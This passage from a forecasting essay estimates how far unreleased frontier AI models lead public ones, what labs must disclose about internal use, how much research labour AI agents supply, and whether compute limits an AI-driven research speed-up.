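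Converting a lag in months to a gap in ECI points can be imprecise. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. At 15 points a year, four months would equal only 5 points, so a forecaster who knew only the lag would have underestimated the gap by more than a third.

The release gap affects the date of superintelligence less than the scores may suggest. Suppose a forecaster extends the trend in public models and expects one to reach a milestone in December 2028. If labs release models four months after finishing them, a lab will have that model in August 2028, while the public date stays the same. The gap would have to be years long to turn a distant forecast into a near one.

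Unreleased models matter more if they show that progress has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The change is modest, but it would compound in a forecast that extends the trend for several years. Labs can also get more from a model than the public does by running it with more compute, 10,000 times more by one claim. They would keep that advantage even if they released every model immediately.

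### Whether delays are getting longer

The first reason to think delays are lengthening is safety. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that testing and regulation often hold up public release while development and internal use continue, which widens the gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks and evaluations before they release a frontier model. The 2026 cases fit this argument well, since safety or security concerns delayed Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. But a test before internal use delays internal and public use alike, as when Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its own staff for a 24-hour alignment review.

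A shortage of chips could also keep models unreleased. A very large model takes many chips to run, so a lab short of them may prefer to reserve it for researchers and sell a smaller one. Anthropic already has to divide its chips between research and customers, but none of the dated cases clearly shows a lab withholding a finished model only because it lacked chips.

Releasing a model also gives away some of a lab's advantage, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep their largest models private for this reason and distil them into cheaper products themselves. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and only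 20% expected a public release. These are predictions about future models, so they don't show that release delays have already grown.

Competition, however, gives labs a reason to release models sooner. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a lab earns back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so every week of delay is expensive. Shlegeris thinks that competition has already shortened delays, and that OpenAI could probably no longer afford to hold back a leading model for seven months. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a lab that waited that long would risk releasing something that customers could nearly match for free.

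Shlegeris estimates that working inside a lab is worth about 2.5 months of advance knowledge, which is close to the median view of the lab staff he asked. This covers all useful private information, including safety methods and corporate attitudes, so it is not an estimate of the capability lead. If all 2.5 months applied to capability, the lead would be about 3 ECI points, assuming ECI rises 15 points a year.

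Competition probably keeps release delays short for ordinary commercial models. It has less effect when a government restricts a release or when a lab judges a model too dangerous to sell. Shlegeris expects that a lab well ahead of its rivals might also feel less pressure to release, particularly if its own models were speeding up its research. The delay and the pace of progress could then increase together, and the capability lead of unreleased models over public ones would grow faster than either.

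For a forecast made in late 2026, six weeks to four months is a reasonable range for the delay. That gives an average lead of about 2 to 5 ECI points at the older pace of progress, or 3 to 10 if the pace has doubled. The upper end deserves weight because outsiders hear only about the delays that labs or the press disclose.

### What a large research budget implies about hidden models

Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The rest could have been spread across many small models, which would not combine into one strong model, so this share does not imply that OpenAI had an unreleased model ten times as powerful. For example, half of the other $4.5 billion or so could have paid for 600 experiments that each cost about $3.75 million, or 1% as much as GPT-4.5's final run.

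Experimental results help a lab train its next large model better, and the public sees much of the benefit when that model comes out. A lab with good results and no new large model is ahead in knowledge, but its agents are no more capable than before.

The number of chips a lab has also limits how large a hidden model could be. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 was 65,000 H100s running for 120 days, or 7.8 million chip-days. A run ten times that size would have needed 78 million chip-days, slightly more than OpenAI's roughly 200,000 R&D chips could supply in all of 2024, so a secret model of that size was close to impossible that year.

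By the end of 2025 the limit was much looser. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and if it used half of them for research, that half could have completed the same run in about three months. OpenAI would have had to pause almost all its other research, so such a run is unlikely, but outsiders can no longer rule it out from chip counts alone.

Shlegeris points out that developers of open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier with less compute and worse data, which would be surprising if the leading labs had large secret advances in method. This evidence is weakened by the fact that open-weight developers probably distil a good deal from closed models. Their models' scores may partly reflect the leading labs' discoveries, in which case the true lead in methods is larger than four months. Distillation also requires access to a model's output, so the open-weight gap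 is little help in estimating what a lab could do with a model that nobody outside can query.

### What labs must disclose about internal models

Three sets of rules deal with internal use, and all of them focus on risk. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out their main requirements:

- SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state quarterly summaries of those assessments.
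- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires a similar framework and confidential quarterly summaries.
- The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, asks for reports on each model that describe how the developer has used it and expects to use it, including in developing or evaluating other models.

Developers must also report serious incidents. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

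A forecaster would learn little about the release gap from most of this. Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the EU code do not specify what information about internal models developers must disclose or make public. A lab could presumably describe its safeguards in detail without publishing when it finished its best model, how that model scored or how much compute it uses.

The published documents can also miss the newest model. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable model. METR thought the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic's staff also began using Mythos Preview, a significantly more capable model, in February.

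Regulators may not know what to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them, but only oversight could compel labs to provide it. It also warns that a lab might avoid the duties that apply to deployed systems by labeling a system "research" when its staff already rely on it for daily work. SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation, so an agency may have little to check a lab's summary against.

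Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend a new report whenever a lab starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report after each significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. Their top priorities for its contents include a broad description of how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones. Even without exact scores, this would give outsiders regular information about how far internal models are ahead.

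AI developers have voluntarily given more access to their unreleased models than the law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. Anthropic later gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would expose commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster.

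## Converting compute into AI research labour

Compute and strong internal models speed up research only if a lab can turn them into useful work. To estimate how much work AI agents could do, take the lab's agent compute in dollars and divide it by the cost of running one agent for an hour. The resulting number of agent-hours then needs three corrections:

AI labour = (agent compute ÷ cost per agent-hour) × speed × success rate − checking time

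Speed is the number of hours a skilled human would need for the work an agent attempts in one hour. The success rate is the share of that work the lab can use, and checking time is the time its staff spend reviewing the attempted work.

Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year on agents, which is less than half of what Anthropic would have spent in the first half of 2026 if it had devoted 10% of its R&D compute to them. At an assumed $5 per agent-hour, the lab gets 100 million hours, or 50,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Because agents can work through nights and weekends, about 11,400 of them running without pause could supply those hours. Counting 11,400 agents as 11,400 employees therefore underestimates their working time by a factor of more than four.

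The $5 is an assumption, but a plausible one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a task worth $50 to $100 of an engineer's time costs $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does it. The $1 to $10 is a price per task, so it already accounts for the agent's speed. Applying the speed correction too would count the same advantage twice.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

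In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents could run at once on hardware shipped through 2027, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li and Bye (2026) explain the method in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, limits how many chips the industry can make. Epoch AI therefore took projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips they would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

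The result is 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, and Epoch AI treats this count as the upper bound. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 58. A lab would probably want its best model for difficult research, so the frontier-model range is more relevant here.

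Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, come from text the system has already processed and stored. Reusing stored text costs far less than processing it again, so token counts make agents look more expensive than they are.

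Because the stored text still takes up memory, newer chips are better for agents than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI models a typical request as having 262,000 stored tokens and about 1,000 new ones. On that workload, a GB300 can do eight times as much as an H200, an older Nvidia chip, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, although its advantage in peak 8-bit operations is much smaller. Nvidia's next platform should do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. Two labs with the same number of H100 equivalents could therefore have very different capacities for running agents.

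### What an agent-hour costs

Li and Bye's revenue figures imply a price for an agent-hour. They estimate that a fifth of the hardware would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served customers at current API prices, which developers pay to use a model from their own programs. A fifth of 33 million agents would work about 58 billion hours a year, and a fifth of 171 million would work about 300 billion. If the lower revenue goes with the lower count, the price per agent-hour is about $45 for the lower count and $18 for the higher one.

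However, API prices include the seller's profit margin, which a lab does not pay when it runs its own model. To estimate the hardware cost, we assume that all the hardware, including its data centres, costs $3 trillion, or about three years of AI capital spending at the 2026 level. If it lasts five years, it costs $600 billion a year, or roughly $0.40 to $2 per agent-hour. Electricity would add a little, and idle chips could add much more. If the hardware did only half the work the estimate assumes, the range would be about $0.80 to $4.

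| Cost per agent-hour | Agent-hours for $500 million | Working years | Agents running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (hardware, low) | 1.25 billion | 625,000 | 143,000 |
| $2 (hardware, high) | 250 million | 125,000 | 28,500 |
| $5 (assumed) | 100 million | 50,000 | 11,400 |
| $18 (API price, low) | 28 million | 13,900 | 3,200 |
| $45 (API price, high) | 11 million | 5,600 | 1,300 |

A lab's compute budget is what it pays for chips, so dividing it by the hardware cost of an hour of agent labour gives the better estimate. Dividing by API prices would underestimate the labour by a factor of 20 or more. API prices are more useful for judging how much labour a lab will choose to use. A lab without enough chips for its customers gives up $18 to $45 in sales for each hour it uses an agent for its own research, so it has good reason to be selective.

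We can check these costs against Anthropic's statement that it runs about 30,000 agents at a time. If they ran continuously, they would work 263 million hours a year, as many as about 131,000 full-time staff. At $5 an hour they would cost $1.3 billion a year, or 11% of Anthropic's R&D compute at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026. At $18 they would take 40%, and at $45 they would take all of it, leaving nothing for training or experiments. So $45 is far too high for Anthropic's own cost unless many of the agents are idle much of the time. The hardware estimates and the assumed $5 are both consistent with Anthropic running this many agents.

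### From the world's agents to one lab's

No single lab could run 33 to 171 million agents. OpenAI had only about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With the same share of the hardware in the October estimate, it could run 3.6 to 19 million agents if it used all its compute for them. If half of its compute went to research and a fifth of that went to agents, it could run roughly 360,000 to 1.9 million.

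That would still be at least 12 times Anthropic's 30,000, but the two figures apply to different times. The larger one includes chips that manufacturers have not yet shipped, and Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay when those chips come into use. Labs may also give agents less than a fifth of their research compute.

Earlier forecasts, some of which *Counting AGIs* quotes, reached large numbers by simpler methods. The researcher Tom Davidson assumed that each copy of a model produces 10 words a second, and calculated that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel. He expected the chips used to train GPT-5 to run 3 million copies, and those used to train GPT-6 to run 30 million, assuming that computing power would grow tenfold with each generation. GPT-5 probably broke that pattern because its final training run was smaller.

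Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that labs could run many millions of automated researchers once AI could do the job. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027 a leading lab would run about a million, each working at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its compute. Epoch AI's estimate suggests the hardware for millions of agents could well exist by around 2027. But current models can't yet do a human researcher's job, and both projections' assumption that future models will remains unproven.

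The count also depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's earlier study estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. The figure falls to about 100,000 if each worker needs as much computation as a human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI cautions against reading the 7 million as the number of jobs AI could take over, because people can do many tasks that current AI cannot do with any amount of compute.

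### Speed, success and checking

Agents often work much faster than people. If an agent finishes in one hour a task that would take a skilled engineer three hours, its speed is 3, and the lab's 100 million agent-hours become 300 million human-equivalent hours. But speed varies by task, because a fast agent still has to wait for a six-hour experiment to finish.

A low success rate can cancel much of this gain. At a speed of 3, the same 100 million agent-hours would yield about 237 million useful hours if agents succeeded 79% of the time, as OpenAI's did at monitoring training runs. They would yield only 75 million at the 25% rate OpenAI's agents achieved at writing the code that serves models. If the lab assumed one average rate for all its work, it might have plenty of labour for monitoring and too little for engineering.

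AI agents usually fail more often on longer tasks. *Agent economics* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it would if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. In this model, an agent that completes a one-hour task 50% of the time completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time.

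Suppose the agent works at human speed, costs $5 an hour and uses the full time on every attempt. It needs 16 attempts on average to finish the four-hour task, which takes 64 agent-hours and costs $320. If a researcher can split the task into four one-hour parts and check each before the agent starts the next, each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole job takes 8 agent-hours and costs $40. Much of an agent's value therefore depends on someone knowing how to divide the work. The exponential model may be too pessimistic about long tasks, because METR's fitted curves fall more slowly than the model predicts as tasks get longer. The model also assumes that failures are independent. If an agent fails because it misunderstands the problem, it may fail all 16 times.

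An agent can have a high success rate on separate tasks and still be less useful than an employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores (Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra), on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Checking the agents' work can become the tightest limit, since the number of people who can do it grows slowly. If staff need one minute to review each agent-hour, 100 million agent-hours require 1.7 million hours of checking, or full-time work for more than 800 people. Subtracting those hours barely changes the total useful labour, but the lab may not have 800 researchers to spare. A lab with 1,000 researchers who each spend a quarter of their time on review could spend only 18 seconds reviewing each of those agent-hours.

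Labs can check samples of agents' work, run automatic tests or have other agents do the first review. These methods work well for checking whether a program runs, but less well for judging whether an experiment was worth doing. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and much less by working on its own, according to an extract quoted by Mowshowitz. People who direct agents closely also spend time on them before there is anything to check, and the formula leaves that time out.

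METR (2026) has proposed a measure that includes these costs. For a given kind of research, it compares how much improvement people and agents achieve as their budgets grow, counting tokens, experiment compute and human labour. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents would be cheaper if they could find the next 1% for $1,000, but people would be cheaper if the easy gains ran out and the agents' cost rose to $5,000. METR's runs with agents were preliminary, so the method does not yet give a general correction for AI labour.

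### Do labs use 10,000 times more compute than the public?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, claims that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does, and so can do much more with the same models. He gives no source for the number, and whether it is plausible depends on whose compute he is comparing.

The claim is easily true if we compare a whole lab with one ordinary user. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are 10,000 times as many as the three that a keen customer might run at home. The $500 million a year that a lab spends is more than 200,000 times the price of a $200-a-month subscription. But a big company can also buy far more AI labour than a single subscriber, so these ratios partly reflect the difference between a large organisation and one person.

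The 10,000-fold ratio is much less plausible as a comparison between one lab researcher and one heavy user. If the user's subscription buys $2,400 of compute a year, 10,000 times as much would cost $24 million, and the lab's $500 million would cover only about 20 researchers. If the user pays $20 a month, the lab could afford the same ratio for about 200 researchers, but most people who use AI for serious research probably spend more than $20.

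A lab could also use 10,000 times more compute on a single problem. If a customer spends $3 on a task, the lab would spend $30,000. The $500 million would pay for nearly 17,000 attempts a year at that price. The lab could afford this for important problems but not for routine work, because 100 million agent-hours would include far more than 17,000 routine tasks.

Little public evidence helps decide between these readings. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents over time, but its published report is heavily redacted. Epoch AI has reported a steep rise in OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents, which suggests that labs are using more of this labour but does not establish a ratio. The figure of 10,000 is best treated as a rough comparison between labs and ordinary individuals.

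*Model access for third parties* (2026) lists several advantages besides compute that labs have over outside researchers, including freedom from price and rate limits, models without the usual refusals, and the ability to train a model further on a particular kind of task. An outside researcher with the same budget as a lab could therefore get less research done.

### What extra compute buys on hard problems

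If a lab does use thousands of times more compute on a problem, the benefit depends on why attempts with less compute fail. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. A hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once, and a thousand make success nearly certain. But if the solution requires an idea that the agent lacks and cannot find, its chance is zero however many times it tries.

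Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, gives some evidence of how AI performs on hard problems. With a fixed budget of $300 or 72 hours per problem, AI solved 2. Across all attempts, which together cost over $220,000, it reportedly solved 5.

The fixed budget allowed at most $20,400 for the whole set, or about $10,000 per solution. The larger total works out at $44,000 per solution. If that total includes the first run, the three additional solutions cost nearly $67,000 each. So about 11 times as much money bought 2.5 times as many solutions. The later attempts may also have used different models or methods, in which case the extra money alone would have bought fewer solutions.

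These two data points are far too few to predict results at 10,000 times the original budget. They fit a pattern in which each tenfold increase in spending adds about three solutions, but also one in which it multiplies the number of solutions by about 2.4. Under the first pattern, the larger budget would solve about 14 of the problems, and under the second it would solve all of them. That budget would be $3 million per problem, or about $204 million for the set, which a large lab could afford. If results like these carry over to AI research, a lab could use its compute to get some answers well before the public does, but it would have to choose its problems carefully.

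### Why many weak researchers do not make a strong one

Copies of a model are most useful when a lab can divide its work into independent parts and check the results easily. A thousand agents can look for bugs in a thousand files, and the lab can test every proposed fix. Research is harder to divide because later experiments depend on what researchers learn from earlier ones. Copies of the same model are also likely to miss the same problems. If none of them detects that an experiment measures the wrong thing, adding ten thousand more will probably not help.

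Research taste can matter more than the number of agents, because copies can produce more ideas but the lab still has to recognise the good ones. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an idea's score is the number of standard deviations it is above the average. The best of 10 ideas will score about 1.5 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Suppose also that the lab must choose one idea before testing any. If its judgement has a correlation of only 0.2 with true quality, its choice from 10,000 ideas will score about 0.8 on average. A researcher whose judgement has a correlation of 0.8 will do better with only 10 ideas, scoring about 1.2.

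A small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), found a similar difference between doing the work and producing good research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

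Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. Labs also have stronger models now. But the study shows how counting hours can mislead. A forecaster who credited the agents with all the engineering time they saved would calculate a large amount of research labour, even though the authors accepted neither result.

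Such engineering still has value when people choose the questions. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only about 1.15. More recent estimates of the effect on progress are higher. The effect is likely to change as models improve, but forecasters should not assume that extra engineering labour speeds up research as much as it speeds up engineering.

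Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* goes further, arguing that when compute is scarce, a lab should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human researcher's. The human's ideas could already use all the available chips, so the AI's ideas would be worth testing only if they were better. This makes sense for choosing experiments, but not for the other work research requires. Agents can write the code for a human's experiment, find a fault before it wastes a week of computing, or reduce the compute the experiment needs.

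## Whether more AI labour yields more research when experiments need chips

Ten times as much AI labour may produce less than ten times as much research, because researchers find out whether an idea works mainly by training models and measuring the results, which requires chips. If a lab adds agents but no chips for experiments, it may soon have more ideas than it can test. How much extra research it gets depends on how many experiments it can replace with better thinking.

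### A formula for combining labour and experiments

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. Here the output is the pace at which a lab improves its algorithms, and the inputs are research labour (human or AI) and experiment compute. The function most common in this debate takes an average of the two inputs that can give extra weight to the scarcer one. If the extra weight is slight, a lab with plenty of labour can manage with few chips, but if it is large, the scarcer input largely determines the pace.

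In symbols:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, L is labour and K is experiment compute, each measured so that today's level is 1. The weight on labour is α, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and if the number of chips stays fixed, output has a ceiling however much labour the lab adds. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^α × K^(1−α), which has no ceiling. When ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could in principle do without one of them.

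The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses the same thing in terms of prices. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will increase its ratio of compute to labour by about σ%. Compute and labour are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), experiment compute stays at 1, ρ is −0.2 and labour rises tenfold. Ten to the power −0.2 is 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives 2.8, so the lab's output rises 2.8 times.

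| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows with ρ between −0.4 and 0 give similar results when labour grows tenfold but very different results when it grows a thousandfold. A forecaster can therefore largely ignore the dispute about ρ when estimating the effect of the next tenfold increase in AI labour, but not when estimating the effect of a thousandfold increase.

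The weight α also matters, though it gets less attention. If a lab buys its inputs in the cheapest proportions, α equals labour's share of its research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of that spending at a frontier lab, with a central value of about two-thirds. This makes α about a third rather than a half. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4. Even at ρ = 0, ten times the labour yields only 2.2 times the output. A researcher on Google's Gemini guessed, according to Inference Magazine, that ten times the compute would make the work about five times faster. The formula gives the same result at ρ = 0 if compute has a weight of 0.7, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds.

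### The evidence from factories

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that a lack of compute would hold research back. They think progress in AI requires both thinking and data from experiments, so a lab that automated only the thinking would speed up for a while, then have to wait for more chips.

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they took one from manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Erdil and Barnett concluded that complementarity this strong would stop an acceleration driven purely by software before efficiency had improved even tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the same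 economists. At 0.5, the ceiling on the pace of research would be just twice today's. The paper cautions, however, that these figures describe traditional capital, not AI.

Erdil and Barnett also observed that, among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms, each about three- to fourfold a year. That would be a strange coincidence if experiments mattered little, though they acknowledged that it does not show that labour cannot replace experiments. They also pointed out that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic speed-up. This point is weaker now, because they made it before April 2025, when coding tools could do much less than the agents labs use today.

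They called all this evidence low-quality and said they could not rule out a σ of 1 or more for AI research. They claimed that a forecaster should by default treat an acceleration from software alone as unlikely.

### An attempt to measure the trade-off at AI labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of compute and the compute used for research. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and they asked how strongly the labs had responded by using more compute per employee.

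They estimated σ in two ways. When they measured compute in raw operations, σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models, σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

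The same purchases can give a high or low σ, depending on whether we count operations or near-frontier experiments. Suppose the price of an operation halves relative to wages, and a lab responds by using six times as many operations per researcher. A sixfold response to a twofold price change gives a σ of about 2.6. If the lab's largest models now also take ten times as many operations to train, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much relative to wages, and each researcher has only 0.6 times as many of them. A 40% cut in response to a fivefold price rise gives a σ of about 0.3. The estimates differ because near-frontier experiments have to grow with the models.

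Whitfill and Wu give one reason to prefer the second version. If raw operations were the right measure, adding the size of the lab's training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This is evidence only against the first version. The second could also be wrong, and its data are poorly suited to the purpose.

The weakest input is research compute. The labs do not publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute in every year, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown of the same year's spending suggests a very different ratio, with final training runs taking only a tenth of R&D compute. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. The fixed ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes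 in the data, so the second version estimates how labs respond to the cost of these experiments while assuming that their number is constant. The second version's very close statistical fit is not good evidence for its estimate, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

The other inputs have problems too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. The pay data come from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but mostly from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on several subsets of the data, and the gap between the two versions persisted. Using only observations from 2020 onwards, for example, they estimated 1.49 and −0.77. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version gave 0.89. A value below 1 makes labour and compute complements and implies a ceiling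 on the pace of research, but at about 325 times today's pace, that ceiling would hardly matter.

Both researchers later worked on Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which reasonably calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. The 2025 study does show that the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

### Getting more research out of the same chips

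In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that Erdil and Barnett's ceiling is implausibly low. A ρ of −0.4 means that trillions of superintelligent researchers, given today's chips, could improve algorithms less than six times as fast as today's labs do. After talking to AI researchers about what such a workforce could do, Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

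Better choices about which experiments to run and when to stop them could save chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that one experiment in 50 leads to an improvement that the lab adopts. If AI researchers with better taste raise that to one in ten, the lab gets five times as many improvements from the same compute. Suppose they can also recognise a failing experiment a fifth of the way through and stop it. The average experiment then uses 28% of its planned compute, and the total gain rises to about 18-fold, more than three times the ceiling at ρ = −0.4. This assumes that the AI never stops an experiment that would have worked. The gain from choosing well is also limited, because once every experiment succeeds, better taste cannot save any more chips.

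A lab could also run smaller experiments, testing an idea on a model a thousandth the size of its largest one and extrapolating. But some ideas help small models and not large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports University of Chicago research in which the algorithmic advances that most improved capability at scale also took the most compute to find and validate. If this holds generally, a lab can find small improvements with small experiments but will still need large experiments to find the advances that matter most.

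More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If a lab halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Davidson thinks this undermines the original objection, which treats the number of experiments as fixed. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed because the lab uses the more efficient algorithms to train larger or better models. Davidson replies that the world's largest training runs have grown much faster than its stock of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, but progress in algorithms has not slowed.

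This rejoinder is weaker than it looks because it relies on the world's total compute, while a lab's experiments depend on its own chips. The leading labs' compute budgets have grown much faster than the world's stock, so each lab may have kept up its supply of near-frontier experiments. The number of researchers also grew over the same period, which could have hidden some of the effect.

Davidson also questions whether factories are a useful guide. In the data behind the manufacturing estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, while forecasting automated research requires extrapolating across several factors of ten. The estimates also come from short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production to suit whichever input is abundant, and estimates of ρ rise towards zero. A factory might take years to reorganise, but Davidson suggests that fast AI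 researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

Moreover, the factory data measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a SAR, which by definition has at least as much research taste as the best employee, could by itself speed up progress by more than the ceiling of 5.7.

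He credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with an extreme case in which an unlimited number of AIs do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, and so carry out an experiment without any experiment compute. Nobody would do research this way, because running the AIs would take far more chips than running the experiment. The example shows only that a hard ceiling cannot be exactly right as labour becomes unlimited.

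Davidson also thinks the formula has the wrong general form, because it assumes that the scarcest input limits research. He sees several routes to better AI, including better experiments, better software around existing models and models that generate their own training data, and thinks a lab needs only one that does not run short of chips. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He and Epoch AI disagree less about that outcome than their arguments suggest.

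### What the growth of compute since 2012 implies

The history of AI allows a test that factory data does not, because compute and labour have grown by such different amounts. Very roughly, the compute available for AI experiments grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the human labour on frontier research grew between 1,000- and 10,000-fold. Compute per researcher rose by a factor of around 30,000.

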